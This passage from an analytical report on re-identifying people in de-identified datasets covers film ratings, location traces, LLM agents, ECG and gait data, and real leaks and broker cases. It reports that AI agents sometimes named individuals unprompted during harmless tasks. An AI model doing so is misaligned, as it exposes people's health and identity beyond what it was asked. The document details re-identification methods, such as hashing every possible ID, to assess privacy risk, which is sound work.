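The weight w makes rare films count for more. A film that 100 people rated has two and a half times the weight of one that 100,000 people rated, because far fewer strangers could have it in their records. The closeness terms allow for mistakes. A date that is two weeks out still gets over 60% of the credit for a correct one, and a film that the attacker has got completely wrong lowers the true record's score without eliminating the record.

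Some record always scores highest, even if the target's record is not in the file, so the algorithm checks how far the best score is above the second-best. It divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores and reports no match if the result is below 1.5. The target may well be missing from the file, because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the rule by running the search, deleting the target's record and running the search again. When the attacker knew enough of the target's films, the algorithm usually found the record if it was there and reported no match if it had been deleted.

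| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
|---|---|
| 8 films, up to two of them wrong, dates within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 films, dates within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, up to two of them wrong, no dates | 84% |

A short calculation shows why so few films are enough. Suppose that every other subscriber's record matches the target's on fewer than one in ten of her films. A film drawn at random from her record then matches a given stranger's record with a probability below 0.1, and eight films all match with a probability below 0.1^8, or one in a hundred million. Across 480,189 records, the chance that any stranger matches all eight is less than 0.5%. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove a general version of this for any sparse dataset, meaning one in which few people have a record that closely resembles anyone else's. For most subscribers in the Netflix file, nobody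 else's list of films was even half the same. The odds of a unique match are lower with location traces, because neighbours share many points at once.

Like unicity figures, the percentages in the table rest on knowledge drawn from the file itself, although the researchers added errors to it. To get real names, they used the Internet Movie Database, where people rate films in public, often under their own names. The site's terms of use restricted automated copying, so they tried only a few dozen users. Two of these matched a Netflix record, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations between the best and second-best scores. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. The two matches are very unlikely to be accidents, but no one confirmed the identities.

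For a firmer check, the researchers used rating histories that some acquaintances supplied from the Netflix website, and found two of these people in the published file. The published version differed in 1 of 306 ratings for one person and 5 of 229 for the other, so the alterations Netflix had mentioned did not prevent the matches. Both searches started from full histories, though, which is much easier than starting from eight films.

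Narayanan and Shmatikov used the Netflix ratings of one of the two Internet Movie Database users to infer his politics and guess at his religious views, neither of which was recorded in the data. His Netflix ratings included much more than he had posted publicly.

### From a trace to a front door

An attacker with a location file can also start with a trace and look for its owner. Unlike Anna's colleague, this attacker doesn't need to know anything about the people in the file beforehand. The trace shows roughly where its owner sleeps, and public sources often link an address to a name.

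Few experiments have tested how well de-identified records can be re-identified, and the literature on health data largely omits the subject. In *De-Anonymization of Health Data*, Aguelal and Palmieri (2025) screened 1,170 search results for practical attacks on health records, genomes, heart recordings and similar data, and kept seventeen studies. They excluded work on location data.

Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tried to identify 172 drivers from at least two weeks of GPS data recorded in each of their cars. The drivers were volunteers recruited from among Microsoft employees and their families. A program estimated where each driver lived, with a median error of about 60 metres for the best method, and looked up the nearest name in a free online directory. The volunteers had given their names and addresses beforehand, so Krumm could check every answer. At best,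 the program named 9 of the 172 correctly, or 5%.

The directory was much of the problem. When Krumm looked up the volunteers' true addresses, it listed only 33% of them under their own names. A program that located every home correctly could therefore have named only about 57 people. Krumm's program correctly named 9, or 16% of those. The cars also parked some distance from the front door or outside blocks of flats, whereas a phone in the driver's pocket would have gone inside. Krumm did not report how many wrong names the program produced, and he noted that an attacker might be unable to tell which names were right.

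Finding the address without the name was easier, with 22 correct out of 172. Krumm then found that stopping the address search altogether required rounding every coordinate to a five-kilometre grid or deleting all points within a two-kilometre circle around each home.

### AI agents and 43 volunteers

Nineteen years later, Swiss researchers gave the same problem to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searching the web and deciding what to look for next. For *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let the researchers try to identify them. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and work addresses rather than tracking anyone. They imitated the gaps and errors in a commercial broker's dataset and added invented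 leisure stops to make the search harder.

The agents received only the participants' traces. They worked out each person's likely home and workplace, then searched public sources for someone who fitted both. The researchers had instructed them to withhold a name when the evidence was weak. The researchers developed the system on six other traces and did not change it during the test. They also searched the web by hand to find out which participants could be identified from public sources. By their count, 25 could be narrowed down to one person and 2 to a household, while 16 could not be identified.

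| Result of the hand search | Agents gave a name | Agents gave a household | Agents gave neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Household only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Not identifiable | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The agents gave 19 names, of which 18 were correct, a precision of 95%. They correctly named 18 of the 25 people who could be named, a recall of 72%, and 18 of all 43 participants, or 42%. For two of the seven nameable people they didn't name, the agents gave only a household, but it was the right one both times, so they had the right surname. For the other five, they gave neither a name nor a household, though in two of those cases they had found the right person and judged the evidence too thin. An attacker less concerned about mistakes could have named those two people as well.

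An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes without supervision. Ten thousand attempts would therefore cost $22,400 and take about 2,800 hours of running time, or a month with four running at once, as in the experiment. If the Swiss success rate held, the attacker would get about 4,200 correct names and 230 wrong ones, at $5.35 per correct name. The 150 traces from the invented bipolar study would cost $336 to attack and yield about 63 correct names, each linked to a psychiatric diagnosis.

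Earlier attacks could also be cheap. Barth-Jones cites a 2010 estimate by Benitez and Malin that re-identifying someone through voter lists would cost between $0 and $17,000, depending on the state. But those attacks relied on demographic columns, which a data holder can coarsen without much damage. The clinic's relapse model requires data on how long patients stay at home, and the agents can work out where patients live from the same file.

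The Swiss success rate may not hold elsewhere. The study had only 43 participants, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 28% to 57% for the share named and 75% to 99% for precision. The participants were a convenience sample, and many were easy to find. Nineteen appeared in a public residential register, 33 on a company website and 32 on LinkedIn. About half lived in single-household buildings. The agents did better with people in the register, so the success rate could be much lower in a country without one, or in a city of large apartment blocks.

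Precision would change too, even if the agents behaved the same way. They correctly named 72% of the people who could be named and gave a wrong name to 1 of the 18 whose records couldn't be narrowed down to one person. If only a fifth of the people in another file could be named, the agents would give right names to 14.4% of the file (0.2 × 0.72) and wrong names to 4.4% (0.8 × 1/18), and precision would drop from 95% to 76%. Wrong names also do harm of their own, because they attach a stranger's diagnosis to someone who was never in the study.

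The simulated traces could bias the result either way. They contained clean clusters around the true home and workplace, whereas real GPS data may be noisier and point to the wrong house. But the invented leisure stops could not help identify anyone. Thees and colleagues point out that in a real trace, a weekly visit to a sports club could help confirm a name. They ran each case only once, so the variation between runs is unknown, and they used a single model with its own safety filters. A different model might search better or refuse more often.

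Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, which makes the progress look greater than it was. The 72% leaves out everyone the researchers couldn't name by hand, while the 5% includes all of Krumm's drivers. Measured the same way, the agents named 42% of all participants against Krumm's 5%, or 72% of those who could be named against his 16%. That is still a large improvement, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it is due to AI, because public information about people has also grown since 2007 and the researchers did not run a conventional program on the same traces. A plain directory lookup might have found some of the 19 people in the residential register.

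Thees and colleagues also did not time a human investigator. They presume that a person would take longer, and they argue that the agents' real advantage is that many can run at once unsupervised. This is plausible, and it matters more to someone with a file of ten thousand traces than to someone who wants to identify a single trace, which a person could always have spent an afternoon on. Many files have been safe in practice only because of the labour involved in identifying the people in them. Thees and colleagues think this bears on the GDPR's test of whether identification is "reasonably likely".

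### The same agents on text

Experiments with written text support the idea that agents make identification cheap, and some include comparisons that the Swiss study lacks. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers and asked agents to work out who each person was. Identification cost one to four dollars per profile, close to the cost per location trace.

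| Experiment | People tried | Right names | Wrong names | Source of the true identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krumm, GPS from cars | 172 | 9 | Not reported | Volunteers' own details |
| Thees and colleagues, simulated phone locations | 43 | 18 | 1 | Volunteers' own details |
| Lermen and colleagues, forum posts | 338 | 226 | 25 | Links that users had posted |
| Lermen and colleagues, research interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | Researchers' own judgement |

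The 67% success rate for the forum users is almost certainly too high for people who want to stay anonymous. People who link their accounts to LinkedIn pages are not hiding their identities, and they probably write more freely about jobs and places. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people, because a careful attacker has no reason to guess more rashly about them. Even if they are right, precision would fall among people who are harder to name, for the reason given above.

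The interviews are closer to health research, because the people interviewed were taking part in a study and the publisher had tried to protect them. Anthropic, an AI company, had an AI system interview 125 scientists about their use of AI, and released the transcripts after redacting parts of them. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the 33 scientists who talked about their past research, and judged 9 of the resulting names correct. They report that Li, who had attacked the same transcripts earlier in 2026, recovered 6 identities from 24 interviews. The success rates are nearly the same, at 27% and 25%, but neither is certain because no participant confirmed a match. The 9 matches cover only 7% of the 125 scientists interviewed.

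An interview transcript can reveal who someone is even if it doesn't mention their name or employer. A scientist who describes a project may have published a paper about it that lists them as an author. Some patients write about their illnesses online, and a transcript that mentions an unusual treatment and a date could match one of their posts.

To measure what the language model contributes, Lermen and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, matching forum users to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. They tuned each method so that 99% of its matches were correct. An adaptation of the Netflix method then identified 0.1% of the users, and the language-model method identified 45.1%. Without the step in which the model reasons about the leading candidates, the language-model method identified 4.4%. It found far fewer users in another test, in which the researchers split Reddit users' posts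 about films between different discussion groups and tried to rejoin them. At the same precision, it recovered 2.8% of the users and the older method recovered none.

The gap is much smaller for the kind of data the Netflix method was made for. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix ratings in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. In the test that gave the attacker the least information, agents identified 79.2% of the records, compared with 56.0% for a conventional matching method. A statistical formula already does well when both files consist of films and dates, but a language model helps most when the identifying details are scattered through prose, which older methods could hardly use.

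Putting a name to a location trace takes two steps. The first is finding the person's home in a table of numbers, which conventional software can do, as Krumm's did in 2007. The second is matching the home to a name. Names are on web pages written for human readers, and Krumm's program could consult only one directory. Agents have made this second step easier, so a data holder can't judge the risk from the trace alone. The participants in the same file become easier to identify as they, their employers and their sports clubs put more about them online.

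Agents may also identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless tasks, although they did so more often when asked. If a hospital analyst gave an agent a de-identified file and web access, and asked it to explain an odd pattern in one patient's week, the agent could include the patient's name in its explanation.

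## Experiments on wearable and sensor data

A file of heartbeats or wrist movements contains no home addresses, so to put a name to one of its records, an attacker needs another recording of the same person with a name attached, such as an ECG from a different hospital or activity data from an employer's wellness programme. Most experiments on sensor data test only whether a program can match two recordings of the same person, without trying to name them.

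### Activity totals from two national surveys

*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used data from 14,451 people in two US health surveys, from 2003–04 and 2005–06. Each person had worn an accelerometer on the hip for a week. The device logged movement intensity every minute, and the researchers summed the weekday readings into 20-minute totals.

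In one hypothetical scenario, a health-care organisation gives an employer de-identified medical records, including activity data from a weight-loss programme. The employer already has its employees' names, their activity data from a wellness programme and six demographic facts about each of them: age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. The de-identified records contain the same six facts.

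The test itself involved no employer and no names. Monday to Wednesday stood in for the named file, with survey record numbers in place of names, and Thursday and Friday stood in for the de-identified file. A match meant that the program, given someone's Thursday and Friday, picked that person's record number. Random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, matched about 95% of adults and 86% of children. Linear support vector machines, which draw a boundary between one person's data and everyone else's, managed about 85% and 68%. (The paper's summary gives "approximately 80%" for children.)

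People often cite the 95% as a finding about activity data, but the demographic facts did most of the work. These are the best results for the 2003–04 survey:

| What the program could compare | Adults matched | Children matched |
|---|---|---|
| Six demographic facts, no activity | 81% | 62% |
| 20-minute activity totals, no demographics | 6% | 11% |
| Six facts and 20-minute totals | 95% | 87% |
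| Six facts and one activity total per day | 87% | 70% |
| Age, sex and 20-minute totals | 32% | Not given |

Most adults in the survey shared all six demographic facts with nobody else, or with so few people that a guess was often right. Activity data was then needed only to distinguish between a handful of people, and adding it correctly matched nearly three quarters of the adults that demographics had missed. Activity data alone matched 6% of the 4,720 adults, or about 280 people, which is far more than the one expected by chance but well below the 95% matched using both.

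The table also shows that coarsening the activity data from 20-minute to daily totals cut the matches from 6% to 0.2% when the demographic facts were left out. Na and colleagues report that coarsening hardly reduced re-identification, since daily totals still gave 87%, but that figure includes the demographic columns, which hid the effect. A data holder who had removed four of those columns and kept age and sex would have brought the 95% down to 32%.

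The set-up favoured the attacker in other ways. Both files came from the same device in the same week, and everyone in one file was also in the other. When the researchers left a fifth of the people out of each file, accuracy stayed at about 90%, counting a correct "no match" as a success. They expect accuracy to fall substantially as the overlap shrinks. El Emam's objection to the credit-card study also applies here, because six facts that single out one adult among 4,720 survey members can fit thousands of other Americans.

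### Why bodies leave recognisable signals

Twenty-minute totals mostly capture a person's routine, such as when they get up, and are too coarse to show how they walk. Na and colleagues suspect that daily rhythms explain some of their matches. Raw sensor data also contain information about the person's body.

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and its shape differs from person to person. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) attributes these differences to the heart's anatomy, the pathways that current takes through it and the nervous system's control of its rhythm. Muscle signals recorded by electrodes on the skin likewise depend on the muscle's size and position, the tissue above it and how the person tenses it.

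As a person walks, a wrist sensor records the swing of the arm and the jolt of each step. In *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025) plotted these movements on grids, using sensors that took 80 readings a second. For each second of walking, a program paired every reading with the one 0.15 seconds earlier, plotted the pairs on a grid of 144 squares and counted the points in each square. Repeating this for gaps of 0.30 and 0.45 seconds gave 432 counts. One person's walking tends to fill the same squares from one second to the next, and a model can learn which squares distinguish that person from others.

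### Seventy-two studies, most of them small

*Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) is a systematic review of this kind of work, covering 72 studies selected from 17,625 records. Correct identification rates were typically between 86% and 100%, and 1 to 300 seconds of signal could be enough. The reviewers concluded that the risk of re-identification is high. Using a tool they designed, they rated 64 of the studies as high quality and eight as moderate.

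Even a well-run study can be a poor guide to the risk from a data release. All but four of the 72 studies had fewer than 100 participants. The eight ECG studies averaged 15 participants, and one of them recognised five firefighters from single heartbeats up to six months after the first recordings. In every study, the researchers had a complete list of the participants, and in most studies they recorded all the data in one session or in sessions close together.

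Most ECG studies still record each person only once. *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026) points out that a model tested within a single session may partly recognise electrode placement or posture, which change between sessions.

Many of the studies also come from research on authentication, where a device checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a person unlocks a phone. The device makes one comparison, between a new recording and the owner's stored one. An attacker with a de-identified file has to compare the target's recording with every person's recording in the file, and each comparison adds another chance of a mistake.

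### One error in a thousand, a million times

Let f be the probability that a comparison between two different people produces a false match. A search through N people that includes the target makes N − 1 such comparisons, so the expected number of false matches is

(N − 1) × f.

If the false match rate f is one in a thousand, a search among 50 people produces 0.05 false matches on average, or one in every twenty searches, while a search among a million people produces a thousand false matches.

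Making the system stricter reduces false matches, but it also misses more true ones. Scagnetto (2026), in *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception*, measured this trade-off on hospital ECGs from 63,895 patients in Boston. With a false-match rate of one in a thousand, the system recognised 82% of true pairs, and with one in ten thousand it recognised 71%. If those rates held for files of any size, a search for one person who is in the file would turn out like this:

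| People in the file | False matches at 1 in 1,000 | Share of matches that are right | False matches at 1 in 10,000 | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 94% | 0.005 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 45% | 0.1 | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.08% | 100 | 0.7% |

Small studies may also make f look lower than it is. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026), a study of 20,000 people, notes that a large group contains more people with similar hearts, and that studies which sample only some of the possible pairs can underestimate error rates.

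This arithmetic counts everyone whose recording passes the match threshold, but an attacker can ignore all except the closest match. Scagnetto also searched 385,079 ECGs from 118,756 patients in Atlanta. At a false-match rate of one in ten thousand, a search there would return about 38 wrong recordings. Yet the closest recording belonged to the right patient 69% of the time, because two recordings of the same heart are often much more alike than the threshold requires. A large dataset therefore protects people less than the table suggests if the target is in it.

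### Larger groups and later recordings

Koffman and colleagues applied their method to people in later rounds of the same US survey programme, who wore a wrist sensor for up to a week. They used three minutes of walking per person and no demographic data. In one test, the program was trained on some seconds of walking and tested on others from the same mixture of days. In the other, it was trained on one day's walking and tested on a later day's. *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* (Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on hospital ECGs. The program took one ECG from a known patient and searched a file for the one other ECG from that patient.

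| Share of people correctly picked out | Among 100 | Among 1,000 | In the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, days mixed (Koffman and colleagues) | 78% | 37% | 10% of 13,367 |
| Walking, different days (Koffman and colleagues) | 28% | 11% | 0.03% of 10,770 |
| Hospital ECG (Macierzanka and colleagues) | 79% | 63% | 40% among 20,000 |

For walking, a change of day reduced accuracy more than a tenfold increase in the size of the group. The program identified 37% of people among 1,000 when the days were mixed, but only 28% among 100 when the days were kept separate. Koffman and colleagues suggest that mood, fatigue and the position of the device alter a person's walk from day to day. This casts doubt on small studies that record everyone once. It also bears on the WristPrint study, which Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026), in *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, cite for 96% accuracy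 from a single day of raw accelerometer data. They are right that the US National Institutes of Health did not anticipate such matching when it began requiring the researchers it funds to share data in 2023, but accuracy would probably be lower than 96% in a group of ten thousand.

The 0.03%, by contrast, is misleadingly low. It amounts to three people, yet the right person was among the program's top five candidates for 5% of the group, which suggests a badly fitted model more than a lack of information in the data. Better-tuned versions raised the two results for the largest groups to 41% and 5%. The second result is close to the 6% that Na and colleagues got from activity totals alone, also across different days. Two quite different methods therefore identified about one in twenty people from movement data alone, in groups of several thousand.

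A shortlist of candidates may be enough for an attacker. When the days were mixed, one version of the walking model placed the right person in the top 1% of candidates, about 134 people, 96% of the time. Knowing the person's sex and approximate age would shorten that list considerably. In the ECG test, adding the patient's sex and decade of age raised the success rate among 20,000 candidates from 40% to 55%.

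People remain easier to identify over time from their ECGs than from the way they walk. Scagnetto matched pairs of ECGs recorded one to five years apart, in groups of about 14,500 patients. In Boston, the program found the right patient 79% of the time after one year and 64% after five. In Atlanta, the figures were 69% and 56%. Macierzanka and colleagues had used ECGs from the same Boston hospital and found the right patient among 10,000 only 45% of the time. The two teams selected patients differently, but Scagnetto's better model probably accounts for much of the gap.

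Nobody has run such a test on a million people. In the results of Macierzanka and colleagues, success falls by about 17 percentage points each time the file grows tenfold. Extending that line gives a rough estimate of about 11% among a million. However, *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) shows that simple extensions of a curve can be badly wrong in either direction. In its worked example, a technique that identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000 identifies only about 21% among 10,000. The line also describes one system from 2025, and Scagnetto's results suggest that the success rates of later systems decline from a higher starting point.

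All of these ECGs came from hospital machines, which use electrodes on the chest and limbs to record the heart from twelve angles, while a smartwatch records it from only one. Macierzanka and colleagues leave testing smartwatch ECGs to future work, so their percentages do not apply to watches. Results also varied with illness. Among 100 records, the program found 89% of patients with normal ECGs but only 65% of those with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical system.

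Many health studies have few participants, so the results for small groups apply to them. If the invented bipolar study had given its 150 patients wristbands and released the raw signal, an employer with named wristband data would have had only those 150 people to search for matches. In groups of about 100, Koffman and colleagues identified 28% of people on a different day using three minutes of walking, and 59% using thirty. Some researchers already act on this risk. *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson's disease* releases part of its data openly but provides the wrist accelerometry only on application, because open release would have broken the terms of participants' consent.

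### When the person may not be in the file

In the large walking and ECG tests, the target was always in the dataset being searched. An outsider often can't know whether this is true, and if the target is missing, even the closest match is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested a program on ECGs from 109 people in several public datasets (their table adds up to 106). The program had to match each recording to a known person or label the person unknown. Overall accuracy was about 85%. The program mislabelled 12.8% of the known people as unknown and matched 15.6% of the unknown people to a known person.

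At those error rates, most matches would be wrong if the attacker had named ECGs for only a small share of the people in a file. If an attacker with named ECGs of 100 people searched a file of 10,000 that included all of them, the program would accept about 87 of the 100 and also about 1,540 of the other 9,900, so only around 5% of its matches could be right. The rates might be better or worse on real files, since the experiment was small and drew the known and unknown people from the same public datasets.

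An attacker who kept only the clearest matches could identify many people with few mistakes. Macierzanka and colleagues measured the gap between the best match and the second-best, much as Narayanan and Shmatikov had done with film ratings. In files of 1,000 ECGs, 29% of searches passed a strict threshold for this gap, and nearly 99% of those found the right patient. But unlike Narayanan and Shmatikov, Macierzanka and colleagues did not repeat the search with the target's record removed, so the 99% figure applies only when the target is known to be in the file.

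### Releasing a model's summary instead of the signal

A data holder might hope to avoid these problems by sharing embeddings instead of raw recordings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording and that other models can use as input. The ECG systems described above compare embeddings, but their designers trained them to place recordings of the same person close together. Foundation models, which are trained on large collections of recordings and then used for many purposes, are not usually trained to do this.

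Embeddings may identify people even when the model was not trained to match patients. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested several such models, and all of their embeddings retained enough individual detail to link scans of the same patient over time, though to varying degrees. The stable anatomical features that a model preserves because they are medically useful also make the patient recognisable. The same reasoning applies to heart and gait data, but brain scans contain much more detail than a wristband's signal, so the size of the risk for wearables is still unknown. A clinic that plans to publish embeddings can measure the linkage risk beforehand by checking how often the embeddings of two recordings from the same patient, taken months apart, are each other's closest match. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy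 in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) examines a separate risk, that an attacker could infer whether a person's data was used to train the model.

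## What happened to data that were released, leaked or sold

In August 2006 AOL, then one of the largest American internet providers, put three months of its customers' web searches online for researchers. AOL had replaced each username with a number, which was the same for all of that person's searches, but left the searches as typed. Two New York Times reporters looked at user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. They traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed they were hers. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) reports that AOL's chief technology officer left, and that the company dismissed the person responsible and released no more such data.

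Arnold had also searched for "hand tremors" and "bipolar". She told the reporters that she looked up illnesses for worried friends. An employer who had identified her from her searches, as the reporters had, but without speaking to her, might have concluded that she was ill. Searches are not passive data, because people type them, but the same mistake is just as easy to make with a location trace.

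### Taxi trips, medical claims and a map of runs

In 2014 Chris Whong, who makes maps from city data, obtained records of 173 million New York taxi trips through a freedom-of-information request, and the records were soon online. Each one gave the time and coordinates of the pick-up and drop-off, the fare and the tip. The city had replaced the taxi's medallion number and the driver's licence number with codes produced by a hash function, a formula that always gives the same code for the same input and is very hard to reverse.

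Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, recovered the medallion and licence numbers in the New York taxi file without reversing the hash function. He hashed every possible number and looked up the results in the file, which exposed the drivers and their earnings. The hashing took only minutes because all the formats for both numbers together allow around twenty million combinations. One type of medallion number, for example, is a digit, a letter and two more digits, which allows only 10 × 26 × 10 × 10 = 26,000. A health file that hides phone numbers or hospital numbers by plain hashing has the same weakness, because a computer can try every possible number.

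The New York taxi trip data did not name passengers, but Anthony Tockar, an intern at a data company, identified some of them from press photographs of celebrities getting into taxis. He read the medallion numbers and times off the photographs, then looked up where each celebrity went and how much they tipped. He also traced night-time trips from a strip club to the addresses where they ended. New York now publishes the zone of each pick-up and drop-off instead of the coordinates.

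Australia's health department also relied on codes that outsiders could undo. In 2016 it published a tenth of the country's records of subsidised treatments and prescriptions, covering about 2.9 million people and spanning up to thirty years. It had encrypted patients' and doctors' ID numbers, left out some rare treatments and shifted dates by up to two weeks. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne worked out how to decrypt the doctors' numbers and told the department, which withdrew the file.

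The following year they reported that they could also identify patients, without breaking any encryption. A year of birth and the approximate dates of a few operations or childbirths often fitted only one record, and they used facts from the press to find single matching records for several public figures. El Emam's objection about samples applies here. If one other Australian fits the same facts, a single match in a one-in-ten sample is equally likely to be either person. But a patient with several well-documented operations may be the only person in the country who fits the facts. The privacy commissioner found in 2018 that the department had breached the Privacy Act. Withdrawing the file did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

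In November 2017 Strava, an app for recording runs and bike rides, published a heat map that merged about a billion activities into one picture of where people exercise, without names, times or separate routes. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan, where few people outside the bases used the app. The map did not identify anyone, but Strava also ranked named users on popular stretches of path. Others soon showed that anyone could upload an invented run along a route on the map and see who had run there. In August 2018 the Pentagon barred deployed personnel from using location features on their devices.

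Merging location traces hides people much better in places where many others contribute than in places where few do. A heat map of the 150 patients in the hypothetical bipolar study would best protect those in the middle of the city and least protect someone who was the only patient in a village.

### Location files for sale

Location brokers collect positions from phone apps and advertising systems and sell them. Thees and colleagues write that brokers usually remove only the direct identifiers, leave the location traces at full resolution and call the result anonymised.

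In December 2019 Stuart Thompson and Charlie Warzel of the New York Times described a file of phone locations that sources had leaked to them. It held more than 50 billion positions from 12 million American phones over several months, or about 4,200 per phone. It contained no names, but the reporters could see where each phone was at night and during the working day. They identified a senior Defense Department official this way, and also a Microsoft engineer whose phone had been at Amazon's offices the month before he started a job there.

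In 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion positions in Germany as a free sample from an American broker, which was advertising a subscription through a Berlin marketplace. Each position came with an advertising ID, a code that advertisers use to recognise a phone across apps. The sample covered up to 11 million IDs, with an average of only about 330 positions for each. The reporters still linked several phones to named people and found visits to clinics. Germany's consumer-protection ministry called for EU-level action.

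Unlike the people who identified individuals in these two cases to expose the data trade, The Pillar, an American Catholic newsletter, wanted to expose a person. In July 2021 it reported that commercially available app data tied a phone to Jeffrey Burrill, general secretary of the US bishops' conference, and that the gay dating app Grindr had been used on that phone. Burrill resigned. The Pillar started with a man whose office and home it knew and looked for him in the data, as Anna's colleague would.

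### Clinic visits and the Federal Trade Commission

An advertiser can target someone who visited a clinic without knowing their name, because the advertising ID is enough to send ads to the same phone. Scaturro and Zenda's *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (2026), published by KFF Health News, reports that Chris McQueen, who had finished leukaemia treatment a year and a half earlier, kept getting phone ads for juice cleanses and Mexican cancer clinics during visits to the oncologist. HIPAA does not cover the location data a phone emits in a hospital.

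McQueen blames brokers and may be right, but a patient can't tell from an ad what prompted it, and web searches about leukaemia could produce the same ads. The evidence is better for people who had visited abortion clinics. Techdirt's *Wyden* (2024) reports US senator Ron Wyden's finding that a broker's data on these visitors helped a campaign target them with misinformation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had brought five enforcement actions against data brokers by December 2024, according to Biometric Update's *FTC cracks down on two data brokers*. They were against Kochava, X-Mode, InMarket, Mobilewalla, and Gravy Analytics with its subsidiary Venntel. The FTC alleged that until May 2023, X-Mode did not remove sensitive places from the raw location data it sold. The FTC says its order against Mobilewalla forbids the company from misstating how far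 its location data are de-identified.

KFF Health News reports that the FTC sued Kochava, a data broker based in Idaho, in August 2022. The FTC alleged that Kochava had sold location data from hundreds of millions of devices, and that buyers could use the data to trace visits to health facilities and places of worship. A judge dismissed the first complaint in May 2023 because it did not allege a significant enough risk of concrete harm, but the case continued (White & Case, *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*). On 4 May 2026 the FTC filed a proposed order that both sides had agreed to (FTC v. Kochava Inc., No. 22-00377, in Proskauer, *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat*, 2026). Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

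The order covers Kochava and Collective Data Solutions, the subsidiary that took over its broker business. The FTC says that they may not sell, license, transfer, share or disclose sensitive location data in any product. The exception is for a person who has expressly consented and has directly requested a service that needs the data. They must also

- keep a list of sensitive places,
- check that their suppliers obtained consent for all location data,
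- tell people on request who bought their precise location data, and
- delete data on a fixed schedule.

An order of this kind has the force of law once a district judge has signed it.

The Yale Journal on Regulation compared the ban with the 2024 order against X-Mode and found that the ban covers fewer kinds of place and doesn't stop Kochava from using sensitive location data itself. The ban also doesn't expressly forbid keeping the data indefinitely, and it applies only to Kochava and its subsidiary, though many other companies sell such data.

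The Kochava case also casts doubt on how much removing names protects people in this market. Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026) says that, according to the complaint, Kochava collected names, email addresses, home addresses and phone numbers and connected them with precise locations. If that is true, a buyer could have bought the names too. A health researcher who releases a trace without names therefore has to allow for attackers who can buy a named trace of the same person. Matching two traces from the same weeks is much easier than searching the web for whoever lives at an address.

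Six US states (Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia) have banned the sale of precise location data, as Scaturro and Zenda report. California's governor vetoed a similar bill in September 2026, calling it "a step too far". A Stanford study found that only 9% of brokers follow California's existing privacy law. Mobile operators also sold location data. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the telecoms regulator in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon over those sales, according to Techdirt's *location data* page.

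### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a research charity that holds health records, genetic data and lifestyle data on 500,000 British volunteers, about 100,000 of whom also wore a wrist accelerometer for a week. Unlike the brokers, it has its volunteers' consent, vets researchers, and requires each researcher's institution to sign a contract not to pass the data on. Even so, its data were exposed twice in 2026.

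Journals often require researchers to publish their computer code, and some researchers carelessly uploaded UK Biobank participants' data along with it. The Guardian reported in March that this had happened dozens of times. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that one exposed file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people. A volunteer gave the Guardian her month and year of birth and details of a major operation, and the reporter used them to find her hospital record.

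UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied that confidentiality had not failed, because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. He also wrote that identifying anyone would require specific matching information that the attacker knew to be about that person. That is correct, but most people's relatives, and many of their colleagues, know their month of birth and any major operation they have had. The volunteer's cooperation made the test ethical, but the same facts would be just as useful to someone who already knew them.

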